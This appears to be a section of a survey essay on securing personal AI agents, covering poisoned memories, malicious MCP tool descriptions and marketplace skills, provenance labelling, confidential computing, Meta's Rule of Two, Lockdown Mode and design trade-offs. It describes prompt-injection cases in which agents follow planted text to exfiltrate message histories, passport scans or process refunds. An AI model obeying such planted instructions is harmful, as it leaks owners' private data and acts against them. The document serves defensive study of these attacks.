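The checklist worked best, but only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they installed it without loading it this way, 71.7% to 83.1% of attacks on poisoned state still succeeded. All three defences are text for the model to follow, so none of them can stop a script that runs without the model checking it.

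### How many known attacks persist

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) use "promptware" for prompts that act like malware. They compared 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 against seven stages of an attack, from the first injection to the final damage. They report that at least 21 went through four or more stages, though their table lists 22. Persistence appears in 17 of the 36, all among those 22. Of the 17, none dates from 2023, five date from 2024, and 12 are from 2025 or later.

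The study defines persistence broadly. In nine of the 17 cases, including EchoLeak, the planted text stayed in an email, document or message where the agent might retrieve it again. Only six involved the stronger form, in which the text enters the application's long-term memory and affects every later session. In one of the six, from October 2024, researchers planted a memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from a web page they controlled. An attacker could have kept changing those commands without sending the victim anything else.

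Since Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, 17 in 36 is not an estimate of how often real attacks persist.

### Add-ons that mislead the agent

Every MCP tool comes with a description that the model reads to learn what the tool does. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned that a malicious description can act as a prompt injection, and that products from Anthropic, OpenAI and others were susceptible. Six days later, the company demonstrated such an attack in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). It connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp tool and a second tool that supposedly supplied a fact of the day. The second tool's description was harmless when the user approved it, but it later changed without the app alerting the user. The new description led the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker through WhatsApp.

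The model had already read the malicious tool's description, so the agent never had to call the tool. Invariant Labs notes that sandboxing the tool would therefore not have helped. The app asked the user to approve the outgoing message, but the approval window showed only a short greeting unless the user scrolled sideways.

Skills offer attackers even more, since they can include scripts that run with the agent's privileges. ClawHub, the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills, let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish skills. On 1 February 2026, the security firm Koi Security disclosed a campaign to fill it with malicious skills. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%, that a later Bitdefender scan found at least 824 among more than 10,700, and that subsequent reports gave a total of 1,184. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026)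 traces those 1,184 to twelve publisher accounts. The skills installed malware that stole passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), which examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, most used the new marketplace for ordinary software crime, but a few also rewrote the agent's own instructions. The problem continued after the February campaign. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a June warning from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, about another deceptive OpenClaw skill that tricked both developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

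### Recording where each memory came from

A harness can record the source of every note and refuse to act on notes from strangers. But the source is easy to lose because agents rewrite what they read. If the model summarises the hostile email as "Travel documents go to the travel desk", the note looks like the agent's own. Louck calls this laundering and proposes that the harness fix a note's authority when it first writes the note, based on the channel the information came through. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted note stays untrusted. The agent can act on it only if two independent trusted sources support it or the owner authorises that exact action.

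In Louck's tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing kinds of defence and never against this one. The guarantee depends on the harness identifying each channel correctly. If an attacker takes over a trusted service, its messages will carry the wrong label, which is why the rule requires two sources.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested this protection on six current models. Each worked as a simulated office assistant for 60 sessions, with 150 planted items per model across five runs. Without a defence, between 2% and 93% of the items later caused a wrong action, depending on the model. Showing the model a label with each note's source cut this to 0–1% for four models, but only to 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. When code enforced the labels, no attack succeeded on five of the models, and about 5% succeeded on Llama,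 all because the simulated user wrongly approved them. The planted text was simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so the figures for undefended agents and for labels alone are probably too low.

With no attacker present, enforcement reduced the share of requests completed without the user's help to 86% for every model, a drop of 3 to 14 percentage points. Almost all of the drop came from genuine facts that had arrived from outside, each of which needed one exchange with the user. For instance, if the user's sister emails from a new address, the user has to confirm it once, and the agent can then use it freely.

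Labels without enforcement were more annoying for owners of cautious models. When the harness merged the owner's answer with an older untrusted note, it labeled the result untrusted, so the agent asked the same question again. With labels alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash completed only 70% of requests unaided.

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts OpenClaw along similar lines, dividing its memory into a fixed policy written by the owner, a trusted zone, and an untrusted zone for claims from outside. The parts of the agent that plan and act never read the untrusted zone. A gatekeeper moves a claim into the trusted zone only after checking it against the policy and what the trusted zone already contains. Attacks succeeded in 6 of 480 trials, down from 372, and the agent still completed the owner's task in 458. Two attacks designed with knowledge of the system failed in all 30 trials.

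The "travel desk" note would stay in the untrusted zone, where the agent could keep it without acting on it. But the gatekeeper relies on a model's judgment, and the prototype separates the roles by their inputs and permitted tools, without operating-system access controls. The prototype's results are therefore strong evidence for the design, but not a guarantee.

### Locking the agent's instructions

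Wang and colleagues also tried protecting OpenClaw's memory and identity files with a rule telling the agent to show the owner any change that could affect its future behaviour and wait for approval. The share of malicious changes that the agent wrote fell from 87.0% to 5.0%, but the share of legitimate changes it wrote also fell, from 100% to about 6%, so the agent would hardly learn anything. Some of the unwritten legitimate changes may only have been waiting for approval, so an attentive owner would probably lose fewer of them but would have to answer more questions.

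Ordinary code can make the instruction files read-only to the agent, which is a stronger guarantee than a written rule against editing them. IronCurtain protects its constitution this way. The agent then can't adopt a standing habit, such as always sending flight details to the owner's sister, until the owner adds it to the files.

An agent with locked rules is still vulnerable if its stored facts can be changed, because false facts can do as much harm as altered rules. In one of the OpenClaw tests, a fabricated memory that the owner regularly issued refunds led the agent to process a batch of them without asking. Locking the rules therefore works best when the system also records where each fact came from.

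### Signing, pinning and reviewing add-ons

A digital signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher is honest. The twelve accounts behind the ClawHub campaign could have signed their malware. Signing would help more if marketplaces also verified publishers' identities, but those checks would make it harder for hobbyists to contribute.

Pinning guards against changes made to an add-on after it is approved. The harness stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the approved version, and stops using the add-on if the fingerprint changes. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, recommends requiring new approval for every change and showing the full tool description at installation. Pinning the description would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration. But pinning also delays legitimate updates, including security fixes, and doesn't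 protect against a skill that was malicious from its first version.

A person or an automated tool therefore has to review new skills. *SoK* (2026) reports that after the ClawHub campaign, OpenClaw began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, but called this "not a silver bullet". Scanners for malicious code may miss attacks that a skill carries out through plain-language instructions.

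Scanners that use language models can read those instructions, but they still make many mistakes. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, found that the best scanner used by a marketplace missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. If those rates held for the 10,700 skills in Bitdefender's scan, the scanner would miss about 40 of the 824 malicious skills and flag about 1,760 harmless ones. Another scanner, which ClawHub uses, warns against installing 45.8% of the skills it has checked. Owners who see that warning so often will probably start ignoring it.

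False alarms often arise because a scanner flags a sensitive operation without checking whether the skill needs it. For example, a flight check-in skill can legitimately handle a passport number, but a scanner that ignores the skill's purpose may flag this as data theft.

### Restoring an earlier state

Once an owner discovers a poisoned memory, the agent has to forget it without losing other memories. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 310 cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model, half of them using OpenClaw. Malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases, and the full attack succeeded in 50.3%. When asked to clean up, the agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but they also kept every memory they should have in only 56.1%. For OpenClaw with its built-in memory, this last figure ranged from 46.3% to 87.5% depending on the model.

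Recording where each memory came from makes planted memories easier to remove. When Motwani withdrew every document containing a planted item, the memories labelled as coming from those documents disappeared too. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved items remained. Motwani didn't measure how many good memories were lost with the bad ones. The labels covered whole sessions, so a genuine fact noted in the same session as a hostile email would also have been deleted.

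Some poisoned notes also contain something the owner needs. If a note gives both the correct flight number and the false "travel desk" address, deleting it removes the flight number too. *memorywire* (2026) found that no automatic method could remove such mixed entries without destroying the true fact, so its recovery tool sets them aside for a person to review. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that deleted content can also return from copies in summaries and search indexes that the clean-up missed.

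Restoring a complete backup avoids these difficulties if the backup predates the attack and covers skills and instructions as well as notes. But the agent loses everything it has learned since the backup, which could be a month of corrections and preferences if the owner doesn't notice the "travel desk" until the second flight. Brodt and colleagues rate the loss of usability as high for regular memory resets and medium for asking the owner to confirm each new memory. A reset also can't retrieve a passport scan that the agent has already sent.

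## Keeping the data from the company that runs the agent

An agent's memory, inbox and files are valuable both to attackers and to the company that runs the agent (the provider). The provider could read them, keep copies, train models on them, or be forced to hand them over to a court or government. Most of the defences described so far assume that the owner can trust the provider.

*The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) distinguishes between AI services that are private because of a promise about how the provider handles data and those that are private because of technical limits on what it can do. A provider may keep its promise not to look at users' data for years, but new managers can change the policy and a court can override it. In May 2025, for example, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would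 otherwise have deleted. Technical limits can prevent the provider from looking at the data, or at least make it hard to look without outsiders finding out.

### On the owner's device

If the model runs on the owner's phone or laptop, the provider never needs to receive the data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists other advantages: owners control their devices, researchers can inspect them, Apple has no special access, and thieves have no central store to attack because the data is spread across many devices.

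The main limit on running an agent on the user's device is computing power. Apple sends complex requests to the cloud because they need larger models than its devices can run. A small model might pick a booking reference out of an email but fail on an unfamiliar airline's website, and it may also be easier to fool with planted text.

Running the harness on the owner's computer doesn't keep the data there if the model runs elsewhere. OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine, but if the owner connects it to a commercial cloud model, that model's provider receives every email the harness puts in the input. One compromise is to divide the work between local and cloud models. CaMeL can do this by running its quarantined model on the owner's computer.

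### In the provider's ordinary cloud

Encryption protects a request on its way to an ordinary cloud service, but the model needs readable text, so the provider's servers have to decrypt it. Apple, which promotes a rival design, gives several reasons not to rely on the provider's promises to protect the data. Outsiders usually can't check a promise not to log data. An update can accidentally start logging private data, and a server that directs traffic can record thousands of requests while engineers trace a fault. Administrators need powerful access to repair outages, so criminals try to steal their logins.

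The company may also train its models on users' data. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, which examines OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, reports that a setting allowing OpenAI to train on users' data was on by default, except for some groups such as business customers. Muse's owners can likewise opt out of training, and Meta says it doesn't share their conversations or the data in their VMs with its advertising systems. Opting out doesn't stop a provider from storing the data for other purposes, or a court from demanding it.

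### In hardware that the owner's device can check

The third arrangement is confidential computing, in which the provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave. An enclave is a protected area of a computer whose hardware keeps administrators and other software from reading the data inside. The data is readable only in the enclave, while the model works on it.

The owner still needs evidence that the enclave is genuine and that its software won't copy the data out. Remote attestation supplies this evidence. The hardware signs a statement of which software it is running, and the owner's device checks the statement before sending anything.

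Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024, applies this idea to whole servers:

1. Apple records a fingerprint of each software release in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. Apple inspects each server before use, with an outside observer monitoring the process, and issues a certificate for keys tied to the server's security chip.
3. When the server starts, it accepts only code that Apple has signed, and the hardware measures that code for the attestation.
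4. The owner's phone asks for a server through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A single-use credential shows that the request is valid without identifying the owner.
5. The phone receives a list of available servers. It checks their certificates and compares their measurements with the public log.
6. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it.
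7. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It also changes its disk encryption key at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

The fourth step protects against an attacker who has broken into a single server. The system that assigns requests to servers can't identify who sent them, so the attacker can't steer a particular person's requests to that server. PCC servers also have no remote login or general-purpose logging, so Apple's staff can't inspect one during an outage.

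Apple, or a government with power over Apple, would have to change the software to keep a copy of every request. The changed software would have a different fingerprint, and phones would not use it until Apple added that fingerprint to the log. Researchers could then look for the change, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a bad release could run for weeks before outsiders could inspect it. PCC therefore makes this copying detectable rather than impossible. The owner also has to trust the phone to carry out the checks, and the phone runs Apple's software too.

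Speed isn't much of an obstacle to running a model inside attested hardware. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype that ran a chat model this way on an NVIDIA chip. With a large model and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, the protection added less than 1% to the response time.

### Siri on Google's servers

Apple rebuilt Siri in 2026 around a custom version of Google's Gemini, with a three-tier privacy architecture, according to Stan's *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that some of the models run on the owner's device and others on Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers with Apple's own chips. The most demanding tasks, including those in which an agent uses tools, go to PCC servers with NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres. A flight check-in with several tool calls would probably go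 there.

Google hosts these machines, but Apple controls the PCC software, and Apple devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the system. Attestation of components that could leak data if compromised depends on at least two independent vendors, so a single corrupted vendor can't vouch for a false machine.

Apple said in June that the Google-hosted version would gain its full protections gradually over a summer preview, so the earliest users did not have all of them. Those users could choose whether to use it. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, reports that iPhones show a permission request for AI features that send data to Google Cloud.

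### What a valid attestation can miss

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* notes that sensitive deployments may still need a source code review, an outside audit, or evidence that the running program was built from the published code.

The security firm Trail of Bits audited a system that Meta built to run AI features such as message summaries on WhatsApp without being able to read the messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them highly severe. Several would have let an attacker defeat the privacy protection while the attestation still looked valid:

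| Weakness | What an attacker could have done | Meta's repair |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after taking the software's fingerprint | A malicious Meta employee could have used them to load code that recorded messages | Strict checks on those settings |
| The fingerprint left out data describing the machine's hardware | The software managing the VM could have added a fake device that read its memory | A startup program that verifies the data |
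| The system believed the firmware's own report of its security updates | Compromised old firmware could have passed as updated | A check against a certificate signed by the chip's maker |
| The attestation wasn't tied to a particular connection | Someone who broke into one enclave could have reused its attestation on a fake server | A fresh value for each connection |

Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational. The audit is evidence both for and against confidential computing, because Trail of Bits blamed the implementation rather than the underlying idea. Trail of Bits also expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

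Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a serious bug in the code that prepares Apple's PCC servers at startup. An attacker who controlled a server's configuration could write files with full administrator rights and redirect some of the server's operating data to another machine. Comparing fingerprints wouldn't have exposed the bug, because it was in Apple's own software. But the researcher found it with testing tools that Apple provides to outsiders, who rarely have the means to look for such bugs in an ordinary cloud service. Apple paid a $150,000 reward.

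Data can leak even when the software isn't faulty. Cohere's *Security Model* lists side channels, such as timing, and physical attacks on the chips among the remaining risks. An observer may also learn something from the timing and size of requests. The Hacker News (2025) reports that auditors of Google's confidential system, Private AI Compute, found a timing leak that could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because many people use the system at once, which makes the signal noisy.

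### The key Meta has promised to Muse's owners

When Muse launched in September 2026, only Meta's policy kept staff from looking inside an owner's VM. Meta promised that a Muse Confidential VM, due "later this year", would encrypt the owner's data and conversations with a key that only the owner holds. The Confidential VM appears not to have shipped by early December, so owners still rely on the policy.

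Meta had already run a simpler product on confidential hardware. *Meta AI's Incognito Chat* describes a chat mode on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app whose model runs in an enclave that Meta can't inspect, although outsiders can verify only part of the system so far. Incognito Chat retains nothing after processing a request, but Muse must keep data between tasks because it has to store information about its owner and continue working while the owner sleeps.

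*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's planned store of encrypted memories, whose keys stay on the user's devices. When the model needs a memory, the device connects to an enclave, which decrypts the data, handles the request, saves anything new and encrypts the data again. This suits an assistant that only responds to requests, but an agent that acts on email at 3 a.m. would need the device to be reachable then, or an enclave that could use the key in the owner's absence.

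Encrypting the VM may also not be enough. Sheasha writes that Muse sends limited data out of the VM for inference (running the model) and telemetry (data about how the system is performing). If the servers that run the model can read an email, the provider could read it there, however well it protects the VM. Those servers need the same protection as the VM, and the owner's device needs a way to check that they have it.

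### Encrypted messages and people who never agreed

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, argued more broadly against personal agents at the SXSW conference in March 2025. To arrange an evening out, an agent might need the owner's browser, payment card, calendar and messages. Whittaker argued that this amounts to something like administrator access to the whole device, and that the agent would probably handle the data unencrypted and send it to the cloud. It would also break down the separation between apps and the operating system. End-to-end encryption hides a message on its way between two phones, but an agent on either phone can read it once the app has decrypted it. Muse later read Signal messages this way, from Android notifications.

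With confidential computing, a cloud model can process messages in an enclave that the provider can't read. This addresses part of Whittaker's argument better than Meta's appeal to user permissions does, but an enclave doesn't limit the agent's access to the phone. Operating systems could limit that access by letting an app such as Signal block agents from reading its messages and notifications, which would protect both people in a conversation.

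Privacy International asks what happens to the data of the agent's owner and of the owner's family and employer. It objects that OpenAI leaves users to weigh the risks, and argues that companies should train on personal data only if people opt in. It also expects governments to seek access to what these companies store. OpenAI's controls, such as deleting memories and logging out of websites, let owners reduce what an agent can reach, but owners can't verify what a provider has kept.

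Some people inside the companies seem to agree that promises aren't enough. Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, who leads privacy infrastructure work at OpenAI, says that designs of this kind offer "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone. Anthropic has published early research on confidential inference without committing to a product. Tetali also warns of difficulties with appeals, incidents and software updates. A provider that can't read conversations can't have staff review them for abuse, and it would struggle to investigate a report like the one from the Muse user who received two unexplained bank balances. I would still favour the confidential design

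 for a personal agent, since an owner can choose to share the records of one incident but can't take back a whole inbox.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued in *Privacy Is Power* (2020) that privacy is collective, because people who give up their own data often expose others too. For example, the owner of an inbox may have agreed to let an agent read it, but the relatives, doctors and colleagues who wrote the emails have not.

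Defenders can reply that people have always let secretaries and mail providers handle their letters, and that an agent couldn't function if every correspondent had to consent first. That argument is reasonable for reading an email to carry out an errand, but weak for training on the email, which doesn't help with the errand and which the sister has no setting to refuse. Attestation doesn't fully answer Véliz either. It keeps the sister's messages from the provider, but the owner's phone does the checking, and the sister may not know that an agent is involved.

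### A hostile email inside the enclave

Confidential hosting can keep the provider from reading the owner's inbox, but it does not stop the agent from sending private data to an attacker. Suppose the flight assistant runs entirely in attested hardware, only the owner holds the key, and the owner's phone has checked that the server's software matches the public log. The model can still read the hostile email, follow the planted instruction and issue a call to send the attacker the passport scan. The attestation remains valid because the server is running the software it should. Running the model on the owner's laptop would not prevent this either.

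Keeping data from the provider can also make attacks harder for it to spot. A company that can read its customers' data might notice the same hostile email arriving in thousands of inboxes, but without that access it needs another way to detect the attack. Muse's classifiers already run on the owner's VM, so similar screening could continue inside a confidential VM. The designers would then have to decide which warnings may leave the VM. PCC releases only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and audited in advance. A count of blocked attacks could meet that standard without revealing anyone's mail.

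## Choosing how much access to give up for a guarantee

The designer of a personal agent has to decide how much a stranger's email may influence what the agent does. Under the strictest rule, an email never determines which action the agent takes. CaMeL comes close to this rule, and it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks in its developers' tests, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. GAAP, which only restricts who receives private data, did about as well as the undefended agent.

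### Whether the guarantee rules out useful tasks

Suppose the owner says, "Do what my landlord's email asks." The argument that no agent can both obey this request and keep the strict rule has two premises:

1. Some useful tasks require untrusted content to choose the agent's action.
2. A guarantee that untrusted content never chooses an action rules those tasks out.

If both are true, an agent with the guarantee can't do everything its owner might reasonably want.

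The first premise is hard to deny. The landlord may want the owner to confirm a plumber's visit, pay a bill or send an insurance certificate, and the owner is delegating the email partly to avoid reading it. *Trident* classes such requests as fully dependent on the content and holds that no policy can always distinguish what the user intended from what an attacker wants.

Many other tasks don't require reading a stranger's text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) sorts web tasks by whether they do. An agent can filter a shop's shirts by colour without reading anything a customer wrote, but it has to read the reviews to report what customers thought. Even then, it needs the reviews only for information, not to choose an action. Willison, in *Prompt injection*, quotes similar advice from Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer. Stuckey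 considered it generally safer to ask a browser agent to fill a shopping cart than to review the owner's emails and take whatever actions they need.

Treating the landlord as a trusted source doesn't escape the first premise. Trident lets an administrator trust a source that no attacker can write to, such as an internal directory, and the planning model may then read it directly. An inbox doesn't meet that condition. A criminal who takes over the landlord's account can send authentic emails from it, and an honest landlord may forward an invoice that a stranger wrote.

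The second premise follows from the guarantee. When both of Trident's information budgets are zero, neither an attacker's text nor the landlord's genuine email can change the agent's visible steps.

### Letting an email choose from a short list

A designer can weaken the guarantee to let an email's content determine which action the agent takes from a list approved beforehand. For the landlord, the list might include confirming a visit, paying up to $200 to the account on file, or sending the insurance certificate to the address on file.

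*Trident* describes a similar case, in which a manager forwards a caterer's email and asks an employee's agent to deal with it. The policy allows one payment of up to $5,000 to one of three vendors on file. The email can determine which vendor gets the money, but if planted text gives new bank details, code refuses the payment without asking the user.

Code that enforces a list of allowed actions would also block the payment if the caterer really had changed banks. The list has to be written before the email arrives, so it omits whatever nobody foresaw. An attacker can also exploit any action the list allows. A planted email could get the agent to pay $200 for a repair that never happened, or to confirm a visit from someone posing as a plumber.

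Some designers guarantee that untrusted content can't add operations to an agent's workflow, but don't stop it from influencing which existing branch the agent takes. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) takes this approach in a system called Baya. The agent's owner may not care much whether the agent makes a payment that untrusted content added or the wrong one of those already in the workflow.

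*Trident* estimates the effect of tighter limits by replaying its tests with each of the system's two information budgets capped at 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, the share of attacked tasks completed fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and the attack success rate fell from 4.1% to 3.1% for an owner who approves everything. With the other three models, the cap reduced the attack success rate to between 0.5% and 1.8% but lowered the completion rate by 8 to 15 percentage points. These figures are rough because the planner might have worked differently had it known about the cap.

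Some of the lost usefulness comes from model errors rather than the restrictions. The researchers read 48 randomly chosen failed runs. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, and in 18 the reading model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped early. Only one run failed because the planner needed text that Trident had hidden from it. Better models should therefore complete some of the failed tasks without any change to the guarantee.

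*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* offers another compromise by defining security to allow any disclosure that the plan would have made without an attack. The agent can therefore answer a meeting invitation even though the answer reveals something about the owner's calendar. This works well for ordinary errands, but it doesn't help much with the landlord, because the definition compares the agent with one that never obeys untrusted content.

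An owner can also accept a defence that makes successful attacks rarer without ruling them out. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which lets a model revise the policy during a task. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test used one small model and one handmade attack.

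The argument therefore holds for requests in which someone else's text determines the whole choice. For most other requests, a designer can keep a useful guarantee by deciding in advance which choices the contents of an email may determine.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published eleven months before Muse's launch, offers a simple way to make this trade. An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

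- it processes untrusted content;
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

The name comes from *The Rule Of 2* in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser. Under that rule, programmers should combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta's list resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property also covers changing state, such as deleting a folder. Willison welcomed this addition.

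Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. To avoid untrusted input, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. To avoid access to sensitive data, it runs in a test environment that contains none. To restrict outgoing messages, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out.

An agent can also switch from one pair of properties to another. It might search the web for hotels, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening the owner's bank statements to see which hotel fits the budget. Planted text from a hotel's website could still distort the recommendation, but it couldn't make the agent send the bank statements out. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision, such as a person's approval.

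Willison soon objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrusted content and changing state as "safe", although an agent with only those two properties can still do harm. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, even one that holds no private data. An agent without that property could therefore change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

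Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule depend on what counts as sensitive. A calendar may contain few secrets, yet an owner who misses a flight because of an altered entry would surely call the calendar sensitive. By that standard, almost any useful personal agent has the second property.

*Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary with the same title as Meta's article, asks how a designer can separate spam, which is untrusted, from private mail, which is sensitive, in the same inbox. An agent that reads the whole inbox has the first two properties from the start, so it has to give up the third or work under supervision. The commentary also asks whether "changing state" includes changing the agent's own memory. It should, because a poisoned note saved in one session can affect the next.

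Meta doesn't present the rule as sufficient. An owner may approve a bad action without reading it, and planted text can still put false information in an answer. Meta also expects the rule to work poorly for background tasks, such as sorting mail overnight, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers owners a similar trade in ChatGPT through a setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for organisations, including schools and healthcare providers. OpenAI said it was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. In June, OpenAI extended the setting to personal accounts.

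OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what users give up when they turn the setting on. Agent mode and deep research stop working, and ChatGPT can't download files. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so a planted instruction can't make ChatGPT send data out in a live web request. Personal accounts also lose live access to outside services and any app actions that conflict with the protections. Memory, file uploads, image generation and conversation sharing still work. In larger organisations, administrators decide which apps keep working. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex.

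With these limits, ChatGPT can't check the owner in or email the sister. It can explain a booking confirmation that the owner uploads, but text planted in the file could still make the explanation wrong. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the mode will keep data from leaving, because enabled apps or an unforeseen combination of features may still let it out. Owners can switch the mode off for a single chat, and they will be tempted to when they need to check in for a flight.

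Willison (2026) approved of the design because its restrictions don't depend on a model's judgment, and also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined data thief. A flaw in the implementation can undo a sound restriction. The security firm Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in September 2026 (TechRadar, *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*; 송, 2026, *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다*).

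### Workflows tested in advance

Lockdown Mode removes whole features. Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store*, propose to keep the features but stop the agent from improvising with them. An agent puts together in seconds a plan that a software team would design and test for weeks. The researchers, from Columbia University and Google, would do that work once and share the result:

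1. The owner's agent looks in a shared store for a workflow that fits the request.
2. If there is none, a team of AI agents designs a general workflow, tests it and attacks it. Human experts can review the result.
3. The workflow goes into the store, where other owners' agents can use it, which spreads the cost.

Suppose a user asks an agent to "Book the Airbnb hotel that Bob recommended in his recent email." A program written on the spot might search for mail from Bob and trust an email from the wrong Bob. If Bob's email links to a document with the details, a policy written before the agent read the email may not allow the agent to open that document.

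A team with more time might instead have the mail app show a "Book this Recommendation" button on emails that recommend a place on a trusted booking site, and book only when the owner clicks it. Planted text might cause the model to show the button on the wrong email, but it couldn't make a booking without the owner's click.

Geambasu and colleagues say that robustness and generality are "fundamentally at odds", and each version of their proposal gives up some of one or the other. In the strictest version, the agent runs one tested workflow per request, and a request with no matching workflow has to wait or is refused. A looser version covers more requests by chaining several workflows, but nobody may have tested that particular chain. The loosest version improvises when no workflow matches and orders a tested one for next time, so the first owner to make a given request gets no more protection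 than an ordinary agent provides.

Flight check-in would suit the store well because many people do it and engineers could deal with partner airlines once for everybody. The landlord's email is harder. Geambasu and colleagues want the agent to pick a workflow from trusted input, before any untrusted text reaches it, but the agent can't tell which workflow to pick from "Do what my landlord's email asks." It has to read the email first, and an attacker who planted an email could then choose any workflow in the store, though each would be better tested than an improvised plan.

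The proposal depends on the untested assumptions that AI agents can do this engineering well enough and that owners' requests are similar enough for reuse to justify the effort. A shared store would also attract attackers, much as the ClawHub marketplace did. An attacker who added a malicious workflow to it, or disguised one as the best match for a common request, could reach many owners at once.

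### Three set-ups for the flight assistant

A designer could configure the flight assistant in three ways.

**Full access.** One agent reads the inbox and files, uses any website and sends email without asking. It has all three of Meta's properties and no supervision.

The work can be split among **separate agents**, which must not share a memory. A mail agent searches the inbox but can't send anything or open the passport scan. A check-in agent holds the passport number and can contact only airlines on a fixed list. A messaging agent can write only to people in the address book and has no access to the inbox or the passport. Ordinary code passes values between the agents in fixed forms, such as an airline from the list and a booking reference. The departure time in the sister's message comes from the airline's reply to the check-in, so the false time in the hostile email never reaches her.

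**Read-only with drafts.** One agent reads the inbox and files but can't contact anyone. It writes drafts, and only the owner can send them. The app that displays the drafts must not load outside images, which is how data escaped in EchoLeak.

To compare them, imagine a week with 20 errands. Eight need only reading, such as finding a document. Six require an action the owner names, such as checking in. Four require a reply that depends on the wording of an email, and in the last two, the owner tells the agent to follow the instructions in an email. Of the 12 errands that go beyond reading, seven end in an email and five end on a website or in another account.

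Five planted instructions also arrive that week. They tell the agent to email the passport scan to the attacker, upload it to an unfamiliar site, delete a folder, send the sister a false departure time, and give the owner a false summary of an email. The entries below are illustrative, not measured, and assume that every planted instruction fools the model and that the code works.

| Set-up | Tasks lost (illustrative) | Attacks stopped by code (illustrative) | Approvals needed (illustrative) |
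|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 0 of 20 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Separate agents | 2 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 4 |
| Read-only with drafts | 5 of 20 | 2 of 5; two more reach the owner as drafts | 7 |

The separate agents can't do the two errands in which the choice depends on an email's contents. They need approval to send the four replies, because free text based on the inbox could contain private data. If the agent can only write drafts, the owner has to finish the five errands that don't end in an email, including the check-in, and send the emails for the other seven.

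Separate agents do better than drafts in this table, but they are harder to build correctly. The designer has to get the lists, the forms and the limits on three agents right, whereas the read-only agent depends mainly on one restriction that is easy to check. The read-only agent is also the better choice for the landlord's email, because it can explain what the landlord wants and draft a reply, and the owner decides what to do. However, it relies on the owner to check the drafts, and a tired owner might send one containing the false departure time.

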